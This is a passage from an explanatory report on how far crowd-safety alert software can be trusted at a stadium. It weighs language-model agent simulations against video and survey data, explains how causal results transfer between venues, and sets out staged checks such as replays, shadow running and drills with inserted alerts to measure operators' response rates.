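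For an operator agent in the stadium control room, the modeller would have to choose a role description (perhaps ten years' experience, six hours into a shift), observations such as queue counts and alerts, and a menu of actions that includes closing Gate C and radioing a steward. If the menu doesn't include asking a colleague, no simulated operator will ask one. The modeller also has to supply local knowledge. The commencement prompt, for instance, includes the fact that one stairway leads to the garage where guests with reserved spaces have parked.

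### What planners did with 13,000 simulated people

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. The first prototype had 100 agents discussing an emergency announcement online. The planners doubted its value because nobody could compare it with real conversations. The researchers therefore switched to the annual commencement, which they could watch, and gradually expanded the simulation to about 13,000 agents in the real stadium layout.

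Before the May 2025 ceremony, the planners used recordings of the simulation to show volunteers where congestion might form. Later, the researchers simulated evacuations for severe weather and a bomb threat. In the severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit at the northwest corner cut by 23% the time it took for 80% of the agents to leave, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The university began a feasibility review of the exit. The planners also changed the volunteers' guidance and adopted separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

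These practical uses resemble the training and "helping people think" uses on Hodges's list. But the planners' acceptance is poor evidence that the agents behave like real people. The planners had found the version in the training recordings credible, although it contained no family members. At the ceremony, the researchers saw that family and friends made up more than half of the crowd, and that the worst congestion formed where students went to find them.

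Li and colleagues then added families to the simulation, and the planners judged that the simulated crowd left much as real crowds do after a ceremony. This made the planners willing to trust the simulation for emergencies, but a model that accurately simulates people strolling out to take photographs can still be wrong about people fleeing a threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed behaviour under threat and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

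### Comparing simulated crowds with video

Li and Shirado later helped to compare simulated crowds with real ones in *Model Capacity Frontier*, which appeared in October 2026. A camera in the stadium's press box recorded the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies, and software estimated people's positions every ten seconds for 25 minutes. Within one clearly visible part of the stadium, the researchers measured three errors:

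- **Number of people:** the average difference between the simulated and real counts over time.
- **Location:** the average distance the simulated crowd would have to move to match where real people stood.
- **Direction:** a score of 0 if simulated and real people walked the same way, 1 if their paths were perpendicular and 2 if they walked in opposite directions.

The score for each measure was the result from the year the model matched less well, so a model had to fit both ceremonies to do well.

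The first model was a conventional one, in which each agent waits for a random time and then walks to the nearest exit. None of the 512 parameter settings tested had a direction score below 1.15, because many real people headed for the field or for exits farther away. The simulated crowd in the area also shrank too quickly, falling to half its peak after 7.8 minutes, compared with 11.3 and 11.8 minutes at the real ceremonies.

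The next version used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, to choose destinations. This improved the direction score in 15 of 16 matched settings but made the simulated number of people less accurate in 15. The agents spread out across the exits and left "too efficiently", while real families lingered on the running track and near the stage. The conventional model had kept more people in the area partly because they got stuck in queues at the nearest exits. These unrealistic queues had offset the model's lack of lingering, much as errors in the catch rate and the response rate can cancel in the control-room model.

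The researchers then let the agents gather at a meeting place and stay there for a while. The table shows the median change in each error across the 16 settings. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Change | Number of people | Location | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the conventional model to the first language-model version | +81 | +0.91 m | −0.31 |
| From the first language-model version to the version with gathering | −276 | −1.18 m | +0.19 |
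| From the conventional model to the version with gathering | −223 | −0.45 m | −0.13 |

The final version was therefore better than the conventional model on all three measures, but the language model may not account for all of the improvement. The first language-model version also introduced crowd-avoiding routes and shared departure times for families. The researchers did not test these features in a model that chose destinations by simple rules. They also used the same videos to learn about the lingering, identify the meeting places, and score the models. The improvement therefore depended on the kind of local data that the agents would have to replace.

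The direction of movement remained inaccurate. The best score for the first language-model version was 0.82, equivalent to every agent walking about 80 degrees off course, compared with 99 degrees for the conventional model. The evidence also comes from one venue, and the researchers ran each language-model setting only once. They plan to test the final version on the 2027 ceremony, which will be a fairer test because they cannot fit the model to it beforehand.

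### Do simulated people answer as real people do?

Surveys allow much larger comparisons. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models the demographic details of real survey respondents and had the models predict each respondent's answers. They compared these predictions with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographics.

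On ten questions about American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, the best language model tied with it, and a standard statistical model was right 62.2% of the time. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

The language models were much better at estimating how many people overall would choose each answer, especially when Chen and colleagues asked them for probabilities. But the simulated answers exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Newer models may do better, although the larger models in this comparison exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest. A modeller who asks a language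 model to simulate an "experienced" and a "new" stadium operator could likewise get a large difference in response rates that comes mostly from the labels.

An experiment on workload is closer to an operator's job. In *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 162 people wrote emails, shopped on mock websites or solved a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version of the task, a more complex one and one with a badly designed presentation. They rated the workload of each version on the NASA Task Load Index, which has six scales from 0 to 100, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. A language model playing a human then did the same tasks and gave its own ratings.

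The correlation between the average human and simulated ratings reached 0.834, where 1 is perfect. Some of this agreement may have been easy to achieve, because the calculation pools all six scales and writing an email obviously takes little physical effort. The absolute ratings were far apart. People gave the ordinary email task a total of 288 out of 600, while the agent gave it 57. The agent's ratings also had a standard deviation of only about 10 points between runs, compared with 140 between people. A modeller who used the spread of simulated answers to measure uncertainty would therefore be far too confident.

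The agent correctly rated both harder versions of every task as more demanding than the ordinary one. It was less reliable at comparing the two harder versions. On the shopping websites, people found the badly designed version more demanding than the complex one (201 against 158), but the agent rated the complex one higher (185 against 150). The agent also reversed the human order for the emails, though the human averages there were too close to show which version was harder.

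Kuo and colleagues show that rescaling the agent's ratings to match people's reduces the error. However, rescaling requires human ratings, and if the agent ranks options in the opposite order from people, stretching or shifting the scale cannot correct it. A reversed ranking would be a serious problem for a stadium choosing between two alert displays.

The broader *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares nine language models with 20 sources of human data. It concludes that a model's success at one kind of test, such as reproducing overall survey results, does not show that it will be accurate at another, such as predicting the effect of a change. So even if a language model predicts a stadium's staff survey answers well, that does not validate its simulation of how an operator responds to alerts. More information about each person improved some models'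 predictions and worsened others'.

### Simulated reactor crews and expert panels

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language models for human reliability analysis. Three agents play the control-room crew in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, while the program feeds them events from the historical timeline. For Three Mile Island, the simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, compared with about 138 minutes in reality.

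This close match is weak evidence that the method could predict a new accident. The language model has almost certainly learned from accounts of both accidents, and the role descriptions include tendencies such as deferring to authority. A hidden moderator agent also checks whether each crew member's behaviour is historically plausible and privately steers them back if it isn't. Xiao and colleagues measure agreement with history using only the runs that passed their checks. A Three Mile Island run could pass only if the delay was between 100 and 170 minutes, so any average of passing runs had to be fairly close to 138 minutes.

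Only 10 of the 30 Three Mile Island runs passed (43.5% of the 23 with usable output). For Chernobyl, 10 of 20 runs passed (52.6% of the 19 with usable output).

The moderator's corrections are more informative than the match between the simulated and real Three Mile Island crews. Xiao and colleagues report that without those corrections, the simulated crew would have changed its mind sooner than the real one did. The agents were more sensible than the people they represented, as in the commencement simulation, where the crowd left too efficiently.

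If a simulated stadium operator were also too sensible, the response rate would be too high and the simulation would overstate the benefit of the software. The vigilance loss is even harder to simulate, because a language model does not get bored during a season of quiet matches. The modeller could write in the prompt that the operator's attention has drifted, but the result would then largely reflect the modeller's assumption.

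Simulated expert panels have a similar problem. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single language model play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts debated how 15 factors affect one another. With three possible states for each factor, this required 1,890 scores, which would exhaust most human panels. Readers can look up the reasons given for each score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

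The panel also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5, which determined how much the score varied in later simulations. Scores ranged from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the highest confidence level and 1.5 at the lowest. A language model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. Cooke's seed questions could test this if the model had not already seen the answers.

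Five experts played by one language model are also likely to share its mistakes. If the experts' errors are equally large and each pair has correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, five simulated experts are worth 1.09 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.11. Asking them to debate may improve their reasoning, but it doesn't give them any new observations of operators.

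If a modeller takes a response rate from published studies and a language model trained on those studies suggests a similar value, treating the agreement as confirmation counts the same evidence twice. The language model can help by pointing to a study the modeller had missed. The modeller should then read that study and cite it as the evidence.

### What agents can contribute without local data

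The best argument for these agents is that they can reveal possibilities a simpler model leaves out. A rule that sends everyone to the nearest exit cannot represent a family that agrees to meet by the goalposts, and writing rules for every such situation would be slow. With a language model, planners can change the wording of an announcement and quickly see how the agents respond.

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets planners add exits, obstacles, volunteers and threats to a simulation of 12,278 agents while it runs. Most simulation steps take about a second. In individual sessions, five emergency preparedness professionals created 14 simulations and made 259 changes to them.

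During a simulated shooting at a stadium, a team member noticed that people who needed a ramp were crossing the entire field because only one exit was accessible. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier tabletop exercises. The team could check the ramp locations on a plan of the stadium, so the discovery was useful even if the agents did not behave realistically.

The sessions also exposed unrealistic behaviour. In the shooting scenario, agents stood in orderly groups because they tried to agree on a plan before moving. When one planner interviewed different agents, they gave her very similar answers. The system used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, for speed, so a stronger one might produce more variety.

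WhatIf is unusually well documented. An appendix lists a source for each modelling choice or labels it an assumption. For example, the distance at which lightning can injure people, about 30 metres, comes from US government guidance, while the speed of police officers is an assumption. Agents react to a volunteer's directions with probability 0.5. Li and colleagues call this a "moderate-following assumption" and cite reviews of evacuation behaviour as its basis. This probability is the crowd's equivalent of the operator's response rate, and a reader who doubts it can check its basis and try another value.

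An appendix cannot list the assumptions inside the language model, because nobody can read them from its billions of parameters. Li and colleagues state that the system is not intended for calibrated forecasts.

On the scale of claims introduced earlier, agents can support the claim that a mechanism is possible if someone checks that its causes could exist at the venue. They can also support claims about what happens in a stated setup, such as "with this language model, prompt and menu, 80% of the agents left 23% sooner when the northwest exit was open". Even that result may be impossible to reproduce if the supplier changes the model.

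A ranking needs more support, in that the options should keep the same order across several language models, prompts and menus. A real decision also requires evidence that these models, prompts and menus cover how people behave. The northwest exit is a promising candidate because the planners attributed its advantage to a nearby area of congestion between students and their families, and the researchers had seen such congestion at the real ceremony, though that observation is itself local data.

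Language-model agents cannot establish the size of an effect, or predict it for a particular stadium, without measurements of real people. If a simulated operator acts on 95% of alerts, the modeller can test 0.95 as one possible value, but should state that it came from a language model.

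## When does a result carry over to a particular venue?

Even measurements of real people come from one place. Suppose careful measurements at one stadium, venue A, show that the software raises timely detection by 3.5 percentage points. The manager of another stadium, venue B, wants to know whether to expect the same improvement. *Transfer* means carrying a result over from the setting that produced it to a different venue. How similar the two venues must be depends on how much of the result the manager wants to carry over.

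The *mechanism* is the easiest finding to transfer. At venue A, an alert can lead an operator to deal with a hazard they had missed. The same can happen at venue B if the cameras cover the places where crowds build up, the alert reaches the operator, and somebody can close a gate in time. These conditions only have to hold at the same time occasionally.

Predicting the *direction* of the effect requires more information. The software helps on balance only if the conditions coincide often enough to make up for any loss of vigilance. If venue B's operator notices 80% of hazards unaided and the software lowers that to 75%, the software has to catch more than a fifth of the remaining 25% to help on balance.

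Carrying over the *size* of the effect requires the most similarity between venues, because all four rates in the control-room formula have to match unless the differences happen to cancel. If venue B is identical to venue A except that its operators are better and notice 90% of hazards unaided, the gain drops from 3.5 points to 0.1, because the software has fewer missed hazards to catch.

### Marking the differences and reweighting

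Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another. They observe that researchers usually list threats to generalisation but rarely state the assumptions they make to justify it, because explicit assumptions attract criticism.

Their method requires the analyst to state the assumptions explicitly. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then adds a marker pointing to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. The result is called a *selection diagram*. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that the same mechanism produces it in both places, and if the analyst has to mark every variable, no result transfers.

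In the stadium example, arrows run to the operator's action from the alert and from how busy the period is. Suppose venues A and B differ only in how often relevant alerts, meaning those about hazards the operator has missed, come in busy periods. The analyst then marks busyness but not the operator's action. This assumes that operators at the two venues are equally likely to act on an alert in equally busy periods.

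If that is right, the result for venue B follows from the *transport formula*:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\cdot P^*(z).$$

Here $x$ is showing the alert, $y$ is the operator acting correctly, and $z$ is the kind of period, quiet or busy. The $do$ means that someone sets $x$ deliberately, as in an experiment, instead of observing cases where it occurred. $P$ refers to venue A and $P^*$ to venue B. The analyst takes the rate of correct responses in each kind of period at venue A, weights it by how common that kind of period is at venue B, and adds up the results. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older. Researchers weight the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

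Suppose operators act on 80% of relevant alerts in quiet periods and 40% in busy ones. Quiet periods supply 70% of those alerts at venue A and 30% at venue B. The response rates are then

$$r_A = 0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.68, \qquad r_B = 0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.52.$$

With a catch rate of 0.50, a vigilance loss of 0.05 and an own-detection rate of 0.80, the gains are

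$$G_A = 0.25 \times 0.50 \times 0.68 - 0.05 = 0.035, \qquad G_B = 0.25 \times 0.50 \times 0.52 - 0.05 = 0.015.$$

The gain falls from 3.5 points at venue A to 1.5 at venue B, although operators at both venues behave the same way in the same conditions. A smaller vigilance loss would also cancel the benefit at venue B (7.0 points, compared with 10.3 at venue A).

### What breaks the calculation

The formula depends on several conditions:

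1. Once the analyst knows whether a period was busy, knowing which venue it was must say nothing more about how likely the operator is to act. Pearl and Bareinboim call a variable that achieves this *S-admissible*.
2. The analyst must have measured busyness at both venues.
3. The alert must not itself change how busy the period is.
4. Venue A's rates must be causal effects, such as those from a randomised trial.

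Suppose the venues also differ in a way that violates the first condition. Operators at venue B need a supervisor's approval to close a gate, which halves both response rates. The overall rate is then 0.26, and the software makes detection 1.8 points worse. Better data on busy periods would not reveal this.

Reweighting can also mislead when it uses a stand-in for the real cause. Suppose both venues classify a period as busy by the number of radio calls. Stewards at venue B send most of their messages through an app, so only 10% of relevant alerts come when the radio is busy, even though operators at the two venues are equally busy. Reweighting by radio calls gives a response rate of 0.76, but the true rate is still 0.68. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skill as a stand-in for age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, but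 if the two populations differ in age, it may not. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the two places.

The software can also make operators busier, because somebody has to check each false alarm. If it raises the share of relevant alerts that come in busy periods at venue B from 70% to 85%, the response rate falls to 0.46 and the gain to about 0.8 points. The correct weights are then the shares with the software running, which are not in the stadium's old records.

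Even with the right variable, an analyst can use the wrong weights. Venue B might be busy for 40% of an event but receive 70% of its relevant alerts during that time. Weighting by time rather than by alerts would give a gain of 3.0 points, twice the correct figure.

### Rarer hazards make alerts less believable

Venues also differ in how often hazards occur, which changes how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose the software divides each stadium into ten zones and checks each zone every nine minutes for three hours, giving 200 zone-intervals per event. It detects 70% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe zone-intervals, a higher false-alarm rate than in the earlier example.

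| Per event | 1 interval in 200 is hazardous | 1 interval in 1,000 is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1 | 0.2 |
| True alerts | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| False alerts | 9.95 | 9.99 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 6.6% | 1.4% |

The supplier can truthfully quote the same detection and false-alarm rates to both stadiums, and operators at both see about ten alerts per event. But over 30 events, about 21 alerts are true at the first stadium and about four at the second.

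This may change the response rate itself. Operators learn from experience whether alerts are worth checking, and the second stadium has about 71 false alerts for every true one. An operator whose response rate matched the share of true alerts, as in one of the earlier models, would act on almost no alerts at either stadium, and the software would do harm at both. A less extreme operator might respond well at the first stadium but gradually stop responding at the second. Measured compliance in aviation also varied greatly with the circumstances of the warning.

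The transport formula cannot correct for this by itself. Venue A's rates of 80% and 40% come from operators who are used to venue A's alerts. If nobody there has worked with alerts that are 98.6% false, the formula has no measured rate to reweight.

The benefit is also smaller where hazards are rarer, even if the response rate is the same. With 30 events a year, a gain of 3.5 percentage points means about one more hazard dealt with in time each year at the first stadium, and one more every five years at the second.

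### Supporting factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has studied similar failures in development policy. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), she distinguishes the claims "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us", of which a good trial establishes only the first.

Her main example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which included feeding, health measures and teaching pregnant mothers how to nourish their children. Malnutrition fell significantly, and the World Bank's evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. A project in Bangladesh copied the approach, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the areas it covered as elsewhere. Carers there had learned some of the lessons, so the project failed at some point between teaching them and improving what children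 ate. In a stadium, the equivalent would be an operator who sees and understands an alert but cannot get the gate closed.

Cartwright argues that a policy rarely produces its effect alone. It needs supporting factors, which may be missing. Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers who attended clinics and kept their children in school, and about thirty countries adopted similar schemes. Cartwright reports that the programme's founder said such schemes would obviously fail in many of the places that wanted them, in some cases because the clinics did not exist.

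Even when the same factors exist at both venues, the average effect will generally match only if each combination of factors is equally common at both. Suppose an alert works only when a steward is near the gate and a supervisor is at the desk. At both venues, each is present for half the hazards, so a comparison of staffing levels would find no difference. But at venue A they are present for the same half, so alerts can work for half the hazards, while at venue B they are never present together, so alerts can't work for any.

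Advice to look for evidence from similar places is therefore of limited help. Cartwright criticises the US Department of Education for recommending trials in "school settings similar to yours" without explaining which similarities matter. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) more specifically requires that the policy can play the same causal role in both places, and that a complete set of supporting factors is present for at least some people in the new place. Meeting both requirements is enough for the mechanism to transfer, but does not determine the size of the effect.

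*Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) recommends finding the factors by examining each causal step separately. For the step from an alert to a closed gate, a steward near the gate is a *support factor*. A police order to keep the gate open is a *derailer*, which stops the step completely. A crowded radio channel is a *detractor*, which makes the step less effective, and a separate channel for gate closures is a *safeguard* against it. In a study of a sugary drinks tax, one detractor was that manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they needed to raise prices less.

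Cartwright and colleagues also point out that the same step can work in different ways, which depend on different conditions. An alert might tell operators about crowding they had not seen, which requires it to reach them early. Or it might help them convince a supervisor of crowding they were already worried about, which requires the supervisor to trust the software.

### Comparing two venues

The table applies these ideas to the two stadiums, using invented details. It includes more differences between the stadiums than the reweighting example, which assumed they differed only in how busy they were.

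| Feature | Venue A | Venue B | What the difference could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Four entrances on open ground | Two entrances next to a railway station | Crowds build up faster at venue B, so more alerts come too late and the catch rate falls |
| Hazards | 1 zone-interval in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | True alerts fall from 6.6% to 1.4%, and there are fewer hazards to prevent |
| Staffing | An operator, a radio controller and a steward at every gate | An operator who also answers the radio, and two roving stewards | The own-detection rate and the response rate |
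| Authority to act | The operator can close a gate | A police commander must approve | The response rate, in quiet and busy periods alike |
| Alert load | 30% of relevant alerts come in busy periods | 70% do | The response rate, by reweighting |
| Procedures | Staff rehearse gate closures every month | Staff have a written plan but have never rehearsed it | How many responses are correct and quick enough |
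| Sensors | Cameras cover every entrance | A roof strut hides part of one entrance | The catch rate, and perhaps the own-detection rate |

Only the difference in alert load allows a simple adjustment of venue A's result. A simple adjustment for the difference in sensors might also be possible if venue A's catch rate had been measured separately for clear and obstructed views. Venue A provides no data on the effect of requiring approval to act, so venue B needs its own measurement or a result from a third venue that also requires approval.

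One difference can be enough to prevent transfer, so counting the rows that match is a poor way to judge similarity. For example, if crushes develop in six minutes and the police commander takes ten to approve a closure, the other rows hardly matter.

The time needed to act is easy to underestimate. Duives explains that closing a line of fences at a festival, even when the fences are already there, requires security guards to receive the instruction, walk to the place, close the fences and redirect people. The latest moment to decide can therefore differ between two stadiums that use identical software.

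Sensor accuracy also depends on local conditions. Duives warns that a system might report a very low density because it does not recognise umbrellas as people. A catch rate from a covered stadium might therefore overestimate the rate at an open one in the rain.

The two venues must also define hazards the same way. Most Dutch events use an informal limit of two people per square metre, according to Duives, but the field has no standard set of safety measures and thresholds. If venue A counts every area above two people per square metre as a hazard and venue B counts only areas above four, their detection rates measure performance on different tasks.

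### One stadium on different days

Conditions at the same venue can also change over time. *What the World Cup Taught Us About Crowd Movement*, from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, describes how researchers at the school used AI-powered cameras to measure pedestrian congestion at MetLife Stadium in New Jersey. They took measurements on all eight of the stadium's matchdays at the 2026 World Cup and at 14 other major events in 2025.

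More than 80,000 people attended the World Cup final, but congestion was lower than at WWE wrestling events with fewer than 61,000. Congestion at the final was also 5% below a pre-tournament benchmark. At three other World Cup matches, peak congestion was 16% to 28% below the benchmark.

The researchers attribute the improvement to coordinated crowd management and a new pedestrian bridge, which gave people a second way out. Both were in place for the tournament, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The crowds also behaved differently. Many spectators stayed for the trophy presentation after the final, which split the departure into two waves, the second peaking about 75 minutes after the game. Almost nobody arrived late for World Cup matches, compared with about 12% of people at other events. Early departures also varied with the score, averaging 12% of the total at two matches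 with a decisive lead and 4% on two days with close matches.

One of the researchers said that "the same stadium became a different transportation system from one event to the next". A crowd model fitted to MetLife in 2025 would have left out the bridge, and attendance alone would have been a poor way to choose comparable events. However, NYU Tandon's figures cover congestion, so they do not show whether operators' detection or response rates also changed.

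Model parameters can carry over between events at the same venue. García (2024), in *Analysis of local density during football stadium access*, simulated spectators arriving at a football stadium and compared the results with turnstile records from three gates. A single set of parameters worked for all 15 matches, but the danger still depended on how many people came and when. In the simulation, the entrance became permanently blocked when attendance was very high or people arrived within a short time.

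A later study, *Modeling crowd flow during stadium ingress under alternative access protocols* (García, Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), simulated changes in how people enter San Mamés, a stadium in Bilbao. It used the stadium's layout and turnstile records from matches before the stadium hosted the 2025 Europa League final. The simulation reproduced the flow of people under every entry procedure the stadium had used during the tournament. It also predicted that the recommended procedures would lower crowd density by about 20%, and that delaying each person's check at the outer security fence by 2.5 seconds would lower the maximum average local density by nearly 80%.

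The turnstile records show when people entered but not how tightly they stood outside, so the 20% and the 80% are predictions of the simulation. The 80% would also be risky to apply elsewhere, because people held back from the turnstiles by a slower check have to wait somewhere else. Suppose another stadium has 40 security lanes and each check takes 5 seconds, so the lanes can admit 480 people a minute. Adding 2.5 seconds to each check reduces this to 320. If 400 people arrive every minute, a queue that did not exist before grows by 80 people a minute and reaches 2,400 after half an hour. That may be acceptable in a large square, but it could be dangerous on a narrow pavement beside a road.

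### A hospital blood bank

Researchers in London ran one model with data from two hospitals, and the results show more directly how a predicted benefit can vary by site. Platelets, which help blood clot, keep for only five to seven days after donation. Hospitals usually issue the oldest unit first, but wards return some units unused, and an old unit that comes back may expire before another patient needs it.

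Farrington, Alimam and colleagues (2024), in *Many happy returns*, trained software to predict which platelet requests would end in a return. Staff would issue the youngest unit for those requests and the oldest for all others. In a simulation with data from University College London's hospitals, this policy reduced the share of platelets wasted from 0.91% to 0.78%, a fall of 14%.

Farrington and colleagues then replaced the London data on units' remaining shelf life at arrival with data from an American hospital, where units arrived closer to expiry. The software's predictions were as accurate as before. Waste fell by 12%, from 3.39% to about 2.98%. The relative reduction was similar to the one in London, but the absolute reduction was about three times as large, at 0.41 percentage points instead of 0.13. A manager who asks whether the size of the effect transfers therefore has to specify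 whether they mean the relative or the absolute reduction.

Even with perfect predictions, the software had no benefit at settings where wards used every unit they requested or where nobody could reissue the returned units. It helped very little when most units arrived fresh, because there was usually time to reissue them anyway.

A supporting factor can matter at one site and make almost no difference at another. The way a hospital ordered its platelets was one such factor. With the American arrival data, perfect predictions cut waste from 4.8% to 3.5% if the hospital ordered the same number of units every day, and from 3.4% to 0.7% if it ordered according to its stock. With the London data, the benefit was about 0.3 percentage points under either ordering method.

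The American result is not a prediction for the American hospital, because the model still used London's demand, its 8% return rate and its estimate of how many returned units could not be reissued. The model also assumed that staff always followed the policy, which is like setting the response rate to 1 in the stadium model, so the 14% and the 12% could both be too high.

### Can venues reuse a generic model?

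Building a new model for every venue would be expensive and repetitive, because people everywhere walk towards a destination and try not to bump into each other. Researchers at BCAM, a mathematics institute in Bilbao, built the San Mamés model. BCAM describes it as a general model of pedestrian movement that the team supplied with the stadium's plans, the surrounding streets and turnstile data, and proposes using the same tool for concerts, festivals and metro stations. Sharing a model also gives users more chances to find programming errors and makes venues easier to compare.

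A generic model can also help a venue decide whether to collect local data. Farrington explains in Cutter's *A Simulation-First Case Study* (2025) that the blood-bank team built its simulator before the prediction software because access to patient records would require long approvals. The team tested imaginary predictions of varying accuracy and found that even moderately accurate ones could reduce waste, so the records were worth requesting. A stadium could do the same with imaginary catch rates before it negotiates with a supplier.

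However, a model that uses a local map may still have other parts that are not based on local data. *PedNStream* (2026) applies a general simulator to the pedestrian network of Delft, in the Netherlands, with seven adjustable gates around the busiest area. Two automatic methods of controlling the gates improved movement along a route through that area, one producing the higher average flow and the other a smoother flow. The streets were real, but the simulated visitors followed a "festival-like" pattern with two peaks. The comparison covered that route, so it does not show whether people waiting outside the gates were worse off. A city could use this result to choose methods to investigate, but would need its own arrival data to predict the benefit.

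Even the parameters that describe physical movement may need local values. *Simulation of counter flow pedestrian dynamics in hallways using spheropolygons* (2013) models people pushing past each other in a dense crowd, where the flow depends mainly on the friction between them. The paper presumes, without testing it, that this friction and another contact parameter depend on culture and circumstances, and it recommends calibrating both in similar conditions before making predictions. The 15 matches at one stadium suggest that parameters can stay stable when the place and the public stay the same, but they don't show whether the same values would hold in another city.

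The main argument for reusing results about operators is that a single venue may produce too few relevant alerts to estimate their response rate precisely. Suppose venue B has 30 hazards a year, its operators miss a quarter of them with the software running, and the software flags half of the hazards they miss. That makes about four relevant alerts a year, so collecting 50 would take about 13 years. If operators acted on 26 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for the response rate would run from about 38% to 66%. With the catch rate and vigilance loss used earlier, the effect could range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.2.

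Applying venue A's response rates for quiet and busy periods to venue B gives a more precise estimate. If 35 of the same 50 alerts came in busy periods, and venue A's two rates are known exactly, the gain is between about 0.9 and 2.1 points. The range is narrower only because it assumes that operators at both venues respond alike in similar periods. If venue B's approval rule halved both response rates, the true result would instead be the loss of 1.8 points calculated earlier.

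## How can a venue check a result before relying on it?

Venue B can test whether its operators respond as venue A's do, but waiting for real hazards takes too long. In the worked example, the operator misses about six hazards in a season of 30 events with one hazard each. With a catch rate $c$ of 0.70, the software alerts the operator to about four of them. If the operator acts on two of the four, the 95% confidence interval for the response rate $r$ runs from about 15% to 85%.

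A venue can learn more by checking the parts of the result separately, as air traffic researchers do. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a validation handbook from the MAEVA project. The handbook covers fast-time simulations (in which all participants are simulated by computer), real-time simulations, "shadow mode" and operational trials. A stadium could use the following sequence.

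| Check | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Review by local staff | None of the rates, but it exposes missing steps and wrong timings | How often anything happens |
| Replay of past events | $h$ and $c$ | What operators do with an alert |
| Shadow running | $h$ and $c$ in live conditions | $r$ and $d$ |
| Simulator sessions with the venue's operators | $r$ under chosen conditions | Habits that form over a season |
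| Drills with inserted alerts | $r$ in the real control room | Whether people behave the same way outside drills |
| Limited pilot | $d$, and a few live observations of $r$ | The effect on rare outcomes such as injuries |
| Monitoring in use | Changes in $c$, $r$ and the operator's remaining detection rate, $h - d$ | How the operator would now perform without the software |

### Before operators see an alert

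Staff review is the least expensive check. The developers of Mallard, an experimental AI agent for air traffic control, walked active UK controllers and instructors through its ranked strategies and some example conflicts on a simulator. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), the controllers found its logic familiar and its manoeuvres sound for those conflicts, and the sessions led to several refinements. This is good evidence that the design makes sense to controllers, but it does not show how often they would follow Mallard's advice on a busy shift.

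Staff at the stadium could take an afternoon to talk through a crowd build-up at Gate C minute by minute. If the police commander's approval would come too late to prevent a crush, the stadium doesn't need to check further.

For a replay, the stadium runs the software on recordings of past matches. Reviewers separately identify the hazards and check the control-room log to see which ones the operator noticed. They also have to judge what would have happened if the operator had not closed a gate, so two people should review each recording independently. The supplier must not have tuned the software on the same matches.

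Reviewers who watch only the stadium's own cameras can get badly wrong results. In the roof-strut example, 200 of 1,000 hazards develop where the camera's view is blocked. If the reviewers see none of those, they count 800 hazards, of which the operator noticed 780 and the software caught 16 of the other 20. They would report an own-detection rate of 97.5% and a catch rate of 0.80, when the true values are 80% and 0.35. Turnstile counts, stewards' reports or a temporary camera could reveal that the reviewers are missing hazards.

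Shadow running exposes the software to late data, bad weather and broken cameras. But the software may detect a real hazard while the operator, who cannot see the alert, does nothing. The stadium therefore needs a separate safety supervisor who watches the output and waits until the last moment when a decision can still be made before stepping in. This wait lets the test record whether the operator would have noticed the hazard in time.

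Four seasons of recordings and one of shadow running would give 150 hazards. If the operator noticed 120 of them and the software caught 21 of the other 30, the 95% intervals would be about 73% to 86% for the operator's detection rate and 52% to 83% for the software's catch rate.

### One hundred inserted alerts

The stadium has to create the alerts to measure the response rate. In a simulator session, its operators work in a mock control room, and the researcher can present the same alert at a quiet moment and again while the radio is busy. In a drill, the team plays a recording of crowding, with a matching alert, in the real control room. Someone else must watch the real feed during the drill, and the stewards need a code word so that nobody shuts a gate on a real crowd.

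If operators act correctly on 60 of 100 inserted alerts, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} = 0.096,$$

so the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%. Halving the margin to five points would take about 370 alerts.

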